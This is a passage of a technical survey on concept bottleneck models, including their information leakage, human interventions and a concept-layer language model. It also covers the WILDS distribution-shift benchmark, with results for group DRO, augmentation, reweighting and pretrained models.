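The bluntest fix is to allow only yes-or-no values through the bottleneck. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that such models start with much lower accuracy and improve slowly when a person corrects only a few concepts, though they do well after many corrections. Its own method keeps continuous scores but penalises the information they carry. With this method, accuracy on the birds rose steadily as more groups of concepts were corrected. Almudévar and colleagues use a similar penalty to restrict each score to its own concept. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* penalises only information about the final answer, and finds that this also reduces leakage between concepts.

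Preventing leakage works only if the concepts contain enough information for the task. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that they rarely do, so some leakage is necessary. He calls leakage benign if it supplies information the concepts lack and stays separate from the part of the model that an intervention changes. To encourage this, he adds a loss term for the model's task error when every concept is set to its true value.

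He tested the idea on a version of the bird task with only 22 concepts. An independent bottleneck model identified 48% of the birds. A model with 500 additional unnamed values, trained with the new term, identified 73%. This model predicted the concepts about as well as the independent model, and it also improved when he corrected its concepts. For a typical species, four of its five most heavily weighted inputs were also among the independent model's top five, compared with only two when the new term was left out.

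This is good evidence that leakage and useful interventions can coexist, but weaker evidence that the model is interpretable, since most of the 25-point gain presumably came through the unnamed values, which the concepts do not explain. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial, but argues that a leak-free model with the same incomplete concepts would explain no more and be much less accurate. That argument may be enough for bird identification, but a doctor who has to justify a diagnosis might still prefer a model whose answer depends only on concepts she can check.

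Leakage also makes corrections less effective under distribution shift. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025), Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues added noise to bird photographs and then corrected every concept. The original kind of bottleneck model became as accurate as it was on clean photographs, because the corrections replaced everything the noise had affected. Models with extra channels stayed less accurate, because the noise still affected their answers through those channels.

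Their remedy, MixCEM, represents each concept by a fixed part plus a part that depends on the image. It multiplies the second part by one minus the entropy of the concept prediction, a measure of uncertainty that runs from 0 to 1. At a predicted probability of 0.99, about 92% of the image-dependent part remains, and at 0.5 none does. MixCEM improved accuracy after interventions on both ordinary and shifted images. But the method depends on the model being less certain about unfamiliar images, and a confident mistake would leave most of the image-dependent part in place.

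### Where the concepts come from

Concept labels are expensive, and even expert labels can be unusable. Radiologists had graded the knees on 18 concepts, but Koh and colleagues dropped eight that were too rare to learn. The bird labels came from non-expert crowdworkers, who might disagree over whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues thought the cost could still be worthwhile in medicine, where it is cheaper for a doctor already examining an image to add a few grades than for a hospital to recruit another patient.

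Later researchers used other models to produce the labels. The 2023 survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* describes one approach that represents each concept word using CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. This removes most of the manual work, but Espinosa Zarlenga notes that the resulting models still tend to perform worse than ordinary networks. The approach also requires concepts that people can put into words and a labelling model that works well in the field, so it suits common birds better than an obscure disease.

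### Language models with a concept layer

Automatic labelling has made concept layers possible in language models. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. Their software extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and labelled over a trillion tokens with them.

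The concept layer sits just before the model's output and splits the model's internal state into a weighted sum of named concepts, a weighted sum of unnamed ones, and a residual. The final step is linear, so the score of each possible next token is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions. A user can see which named concepts raised a token's score, and can strengthen or suppress one of them without retraining. To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues sometimes replaced the predicted concepts with the labelled ones during training, an idea they took from the independent scheme of 2020. They also penalised overlap between the named and unnamed parts.

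Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller experiments across a thousandfold range of computation, the concept layer reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. The larger models in these experiments predicted concepts more accurately and relied less on the residual.

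The layer's residual is whatever the other two parts leave over, so in normal use the three add up to the original state and nothing is held back, unlike in a bottleneck in the 2020 sense. The exact sum also does not guarantee that a concept matches its label. How much a user learns depends on how much of the prediction is attributed to named concepts and on the quality of the machine-generated labels. Researchers have also added concept layers to models that generate images and, in *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* (2026), to models that design molecules.

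### Do interventions help people?

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested the models with real users instead of the simulated expert used in 2020. Its two studies had 705 participants in total. One group sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and the other told two species of sparrow apart. Some participants worked alone, some saw the model's answer, some also saw its six concepts, and some could correct those concepts. The model was right on eight of every ten items.

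On the sparrows, people working alone were right 73% of the time. Accuracy was 79% when people saw the model's answer, 82% when they also saw its concepts, and 83% when they could also correct those concepts. Only the two versions with concepts were significantly better than working alone, and neither was significantly better than showing only the answer. The model alone would have scored 80%.

About a third of the people who could correct concepts never did. Among the rest, accuracy was 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the model's answer, though they may simply have been more careful. On the emails, concepts such as "time pressure" were harder to judge, and correcting them brought no gain. Seeing the concepts did help people there when the model's answer was wrong, with 68% of their decisions right, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer.

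Bogani and colleagues' participants, who were recruited online, changed 33% of the wrong concepts on the sparrows and 22% on the emails, whereas the simulated expert corrected every concept it was asked about. The gains reported in 2020 therefore show what interventions could achieve with a diligent expert, and these participants got only a small part of that benefit.

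## Distribution shift and the WILDS benchmark since 2021

The bird photographs with changed backgrounds were an artificial distribution shift. Many researchers relied on such shifts, including recoloured digits and a move from cartoons to photographs. A method that works on them may still fail when a new hospital stains its tissue slides differently. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) therefore built *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets whose shifts arise in practice. They published it at a conference in 2021, and researchers still use it.

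### Mixtures of domains

WILDS treats all data as coming from domains, such as hospitals, cameras or countries. Each domain d has its own distribution P_d of inputs and correct answers. The training and test data mix these domains with different weights:

P_train = Σ q_d^train P_d

P_test = Σ q_d^test P_d

Suppose a model makes errors on 5% of the slides from hospital A and 40% of those from hospital B. If 90% of the slides come from A, its average error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%. If the two hospitals send equal numbers, the average rises to 22.5%, even though the model's error rate at each hospital is unchanged.

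This is a subpopulation shift because both hospitals were in the training data. In domain generalization, the training data contains nothing from the test domains. If the model is used at a new hospital, C, its errors at A and B are only a rough guide to its errors there.

Researchers usually score domain generalization by average error on the new domains. For subpopulation shift, they prefer the error on the worst domain. The error on any mixture is a weighted average of the domains' errors, so it can't exceed the worst domain's error. In the example, the error is at most 40% for any mix of A and B, but it equals 8.5% for only one mix.

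### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, aims to improve a model's performance on its worst group by training it to minimise that group's loss instead of the average loss. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Koh, Hashimoto and colleagues found that group DRO often made no difference to large networks unless they also changed how closely the networks fitted their training data.

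One of their tasks was to tell blond from dark hair in 162,770 photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 showed blond men, so a network could do well on average by treating a male face as a sign of dark hair. Standard training gave 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% on the worst group, and group DRO gave the same worst-group accuracy.

The networks were large enough to fit nearly every training photograph, including the rare ones. The training loss was therefore close to zero for every group, so group DRO had nothing left to reduce, and the failure appeared only on new photographs.

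Sagawa and colleagues then made the penalty on large parameters 1,000 times as strong as usual, so that the network could no longer fit every training example. Standard training now did poorly on the rare group, with 37.8% accuracy on the worst group, while group DRO reached 86.7%. Group DRO's average accuracy was 93.5%, about a point lower than with the usual penalty. Stopping training early also worked, and it helped on a language task where the stronger penalty did not. Group DRO is harder to use in practice, though, because someone has to label the group of every training example.

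### The ten datasets

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Domains | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Animal species in a camera-trap photo | Cameras | New domains |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour in a patch of tissue | Hospitals | New domains |
| RxRx1 | Genetic treatment a cell received | Experimental batches | New domains |
| OGB-MolPCBA | A molecule's results in 128 laboratory tests | Molecular scaffolds | New domains |
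| GlobalWheat | Position of wheat heads in a field | Places and sessions | New domains |
| CivilComments | Whether an online comment is toxic | Demographic groups mentioned | New proportions |
| FMoW | Building or land use in a satellite image | Years and regions | Both |
| PovertyMap | Wealth of an area in a satellite image | Countries, urban or rural | Both |
| Amazon | Star rating of a review | Reviewers | Both |
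| Py150 | Next token in a Python program | Code repositories | Both |

Koh and colleagues chose the datasets with specialists in each field, using three criteria. The shift had to cause a large drop in the performance of standard models, the task and its scoring had to match a real use, and a solution had to seem possible, because no model can withstand every conceivable shift. To meet the third criterion, the training data cover several domains and record which one each example came from. The iWildCam training set, for instance, has photographs from more than 200 cameras, so a method can learn what varies between cameras.

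### How large are the gaps?

A model's accuracy may drop on new data because that data is harder, so the drop alone does not prove that the shift caused it. For example, wheat grows more densely in some regions, and crowded wheat heads are hard to pick out even for a model trained on them. Koh and colleagues therefore preferred to keep the test data fixed and change the training data. They compared a model trained only on the official training domains with one also trained on examples from the test domains.

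Comparing a model with one trained on the test domains takes a lot of labelled data from those domains. Where Koh and his colleagues lacked it, they usually compared the model's performance on held-out examples from its training domains with its performance on the new ones. This comparison is reasonable for iWildCam, because they split hundreds of cameras at random and the two sets should be about equally difficult. It is weaker for Camelyon17, because only one of its five hospitals is in the test set.

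The table gives results for three of the datasets that involve new domains, and for CivilComments, which does not. The last three columns show methods designed for distribution shift. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the mean and covariance of the network's features. IRM penalises features for which the best classifier varies from domain to domain.

| Dataset and measure | Standard training, in-distribution | Standard training, out-of-distribution | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
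|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| FMoW, worst-region accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | 92.2 (average) | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

Half the Camelyon17 patches contain tumour, so guessing would score 50%, and the shift removed about half of the model's advantage over chance. iWildCam uses macro F1, which combines missed animals and false alarms into a score for each species and then averages those scores, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

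FMoW combines both kinds of shift. The model trains on satellite images from before 2013 and is tested on images from 2016 onwards, and its score is its accuracy in the region where it does worst. Accuracy differed between regions only when the test images came from later years, so testing each shift separately would not have revealed the difference.

The methods designed for distribution shift mostly did no better than standard training and sometimes did much worse. Group DRO helped on CivilComments, the task closest to the one it was designed for, but a 22-point gap remained. CORAL and IRM also did well there, but Koh and colleagues traced this to their code, which trained the models on more examples from the minority groups.

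### Shifts that caused no drop

Koh and colleagues also reported shifts they had examined but left out of the benchmark. They trained models to recognise which of nine kinds of object, such as cars and traffic lights, appeared in driving photographs. A model trained on photographs from New York scored 87.9% there and 86.9% in California. Another, trained on photographs from all times of day, scored 87.1% on a similar mixture and 89.7% on photographs taken outside daytime. Other researchers had found drops on the same photographs when the model had to draw a box around each object, which is harder in the dark than recognising a car from its tail lights.

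A model trained to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews written between 2000 and 2013 did nearly as well on reviews from 2014 to 2018 as a model trained on reviews from that later period, trailing it by at most 1.1 points in any year.

In a third case, the gap was large but the shift did not cause it. Koh and colleagues used records of New York police stops to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. They said they opposed the policy, which they called discriminatory, and wanted only to study the data. The model did worse for Black and Hispanic pedestrians, although these groups made up more than 90% of the stops. Training on Black pedestrians alone changed the model's precision for them by less than 0.005. The records for these groups were apparently noisier, possibly because of biased policing, and methods for handling distribution shift could not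 have fixed that.

Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which shift lowers performance, so developers can't use WILDS to estimate how often shifts do harm or how large the typical gap is. It works better as a collection of known failures on which to test remedies. A remedy that succeeds on WILDS might still reduce accuracy in the many settings where standard training already works well, so a developer would want to test it there too.

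### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), including Koh, found in *Accuracy on the Line* that a model's accuracy on familiar data is often tightly linked to its accuracy elsewhere, even when there is a gap between the two. They trained many kinds of model and plotted out-of-distribution accuracy against in-distribution accuracy, on axes that stretch out the differences near 0% and 100%. For 162 models on FMoW, the points lay close to a straight line, with an R² of 0.984, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

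The line makes the gap predictable, though it doesn't remove it. A team with a better model on ordinary tests can expect it to do better on shifted data too. The line also gives a stricter standard for new methods, because a method that raises both scores along the line has produced a better model without making it less sensitive to the shift, which would require rising above the line.

Camelyon17 was an exception. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from the hospitals in their training data scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on slides from a new hospital, so ordinary test scores would be almost no help to a hospital choosing between them.

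### Unlabelled data, augmentation and reweighting

Hospitals and camera networks collect far more images than people label. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets and tested methods for learning from them. Most of the methods did no better than standard training. The clearest success was on Camelyon17, where a network that first learned features from the new hospital's unlabelled slides reached 91.4% accuracy, compared with 82.0% for standard training with the same image augmentation.

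On iWildCam, none of the methods helped, even with 819,120 extra unlabeled photographs from other cameras. When Sagawa and colleagues used the labels for those photographs in standard training, the score on new cameras rose from 32.2 to 44.0. The photographs therefore contained useful information that the methods could not extract without labels.

Augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of its data, needs no new examples. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023), Gao, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues asked which features the alterations should change. Some features that vary between wildlife cameras are misleading, such as the number of trees in view. Others are useful, such as whether the camera is in a savanna or a forest, because habitat helps predict which animals appear. Methods that remove every difference between domains discard these useful features too.

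Gao and colleagues analysed this in a linear model with unlimited data from each of D training domains. A model that ignores all the features that vary between domains has a fixed amount of extra error. If there are p such features, and D is smaller than p, ordinary training leaves on average at least a share 1 − D/p of that error. With 50 cameras and 505 features, the share is at least 90%. More photographs from the same cameras would not help, because identifying the misleading features requires data from more cameras. Targeted augmentation randomises the misleading features, so the model only has to learn about the useful ones, and its extra error falls roughly in proportion to (log D)/D.

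For iWildCam, they pasted each animal onto backgrounds from cameras that had also photographed its species. This gave a macro F1 of 36.5 on new cameras, compared with 34.7 for pasting animals onto any background and 33.3 for the best competing method. On Camelyon17, randomly varying the colour of the stains gave 90.5%, compared with 75.3% for the best competitor. Results on this dataset depend heavily on the run and the set-up, and standard training had reached 82.0% in the 2021 experiments, more than that competitor.

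Both augmentations require someone to know which features are misleading. In *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead used a small set of examples with group labels to decide how much weight to give the other training examples. The method uses influence functions, which Koh, a co-author, had used with Liang to trace the hospital readmission errors to four children.

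The method first trains a network normally on most of the data. It then freezes all but the last layer and trains that layer on held-out examples. An influence function estimates how giving each held-out example more weight would change the loss on each group in the labelled set. The method raises the weight of examples that would help high-loss groups, lowers the weight of those that would hurt them, retrains the layer and repeats.

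Restricting the calculation to the last layer avoids many of the problems influence functions have with deep networks. With a penalty on large parameters, the layer's loss has a single minimum, and its Hessian is small enough to invert. When Qiao and colleagues left out the inverse Hessian, average worst-group accuracy over four datasets fell from 82.5% to 79.4%.

On CivilComments, the method's worst-group accuracy was 71.7%, compared with 55.6% for standard training and 70.0% for group DRO. A simpler method that balances the groups did slightly better, at 72.0%, but both it and group DRO need group labels for all the training data. Flipping up to 40% of the class labels in the held-back examples did little damage, because the method gave most of the mislabelled minority examples a weight near zero. The method lowered average accuracy, as methods that protect the worst group often do.

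### Have large pretrained models closed the gaps?

Models now detect tumours nearly as well in a new hospital as in familiar ones. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large version of CLIP, an image-and-text model, which scored 99.5% on familiar hospitals and 96.0% on the new one. Their stain augmentation raised the score on the new hospital to 97.1%. Smaller models have come close. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) reports an average of 96.7% with a pretrained ResNet-50, a standard image network, compared with 88.7% for the same network with ordinary training.

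The camera-trap gap has been harder to close. The fine-tuned CLIP scored 55.6 on familiar cameras and 43.5 on new ones. Both scores rose a lot, but the gap shrank only from 16 points to 12. Standard training had already reached almost the same score on new cameras, 44.0, with labels for 819,120 more photographs. Targeted augmentation added another two points. The method in *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* raised ResNet-50's score only from 31.3 to 32.7.

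Fine-tuning still matters for these tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) found that a smaller CLIP model did poorly on both iWildCam and FMoW without fine-tuning and improved substantially with it. One popular fine-tuning method scored well on familiar data but gained less on shifted data. The paper's method had the best out-of-distribution score on both datasets.

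*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the domains in standard benchmarks are not well separated and that CLIP is already accurate on them without fine-tuning, possibly because its pretraining data included similar images. This criticism applies less to iWildCam and FMoW, where CLIP performs poorly without fine-tuning. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits WILDS with showing that large performance gaps remain on natural shifts, even for methods that excel on synthetic ones.

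Other weaknesses concern measurement. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) warns against scoring models on their worst iWildCam location, because some locations have only a few test images. At a camera with four images, one mistake lowers the score by 25 points. The paper instead averages over locations with at least 50 images. The official macro F1 score may have a similar problem with species that appear in only a few test photographs. Camelyon17 still has a single test hospital. Koh and colleagues warned in the original paper that developers could overfit to it, so a score of 97% there is weak evidence of how well a model would do at a hospital outside the dataset.

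### When nobody knows the training data

In the WILDS formula, a hospital is new if its weight in the training data was zero. Outsiders can't check this for CLIP because OpenAI did not release the image and caption pairs it trained the model on. If those pairs included slides from the test hospital, the 96.0% would overstate how well the model does at a new hospital. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) cites evidence that having test domains in the pretraining data substantially affects scores.

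One answer is to estimate the overlap. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that handle images and text, compares its images with the training data of open models. It concludes with 95% confidence that the overlap is no more than 5% for at least 90% of such models, and uses this result to argue about closed models. The estimate is useful for open models, but extending it to closed ones assumes that their developers collected similar data, which outsiders can't verify.

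*Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) instead defines an input as out-of-distribution with respect to a particular stage of training, because a large model goes through several stages, each with its own data. A slide could be in-distribution for pretraining but out-of-distribution for fine-tuning. This definition makes claims more precise, and most WILDS results for pretrained models are best read as claims about fine-tuning. But pretraining data are often partly or wholly hidden, as the paper acknowledges, and the definition can't be used to classify a slide with respect to a stage whose data are hidden.

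*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) broadens the idea of a distribution for language models to include the user's goals, the form of the interaction and the rule for scoring answers. A model's behaviour can change what people ask it next. Koh and colleagues had left this kind of feedback loop out of WILDS. The book therefore likens robustness to monitoring a changing system, where a single benchmark score soon goes out of date.

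Monitoring does not require knowing what was in the pretraining data, but on its own it detects failures only after they have reached users. A hospital can catch some failures earlier by testing a model on slides its laboratory prepared after the model's training ended, since those slides cannot have been in the training data.
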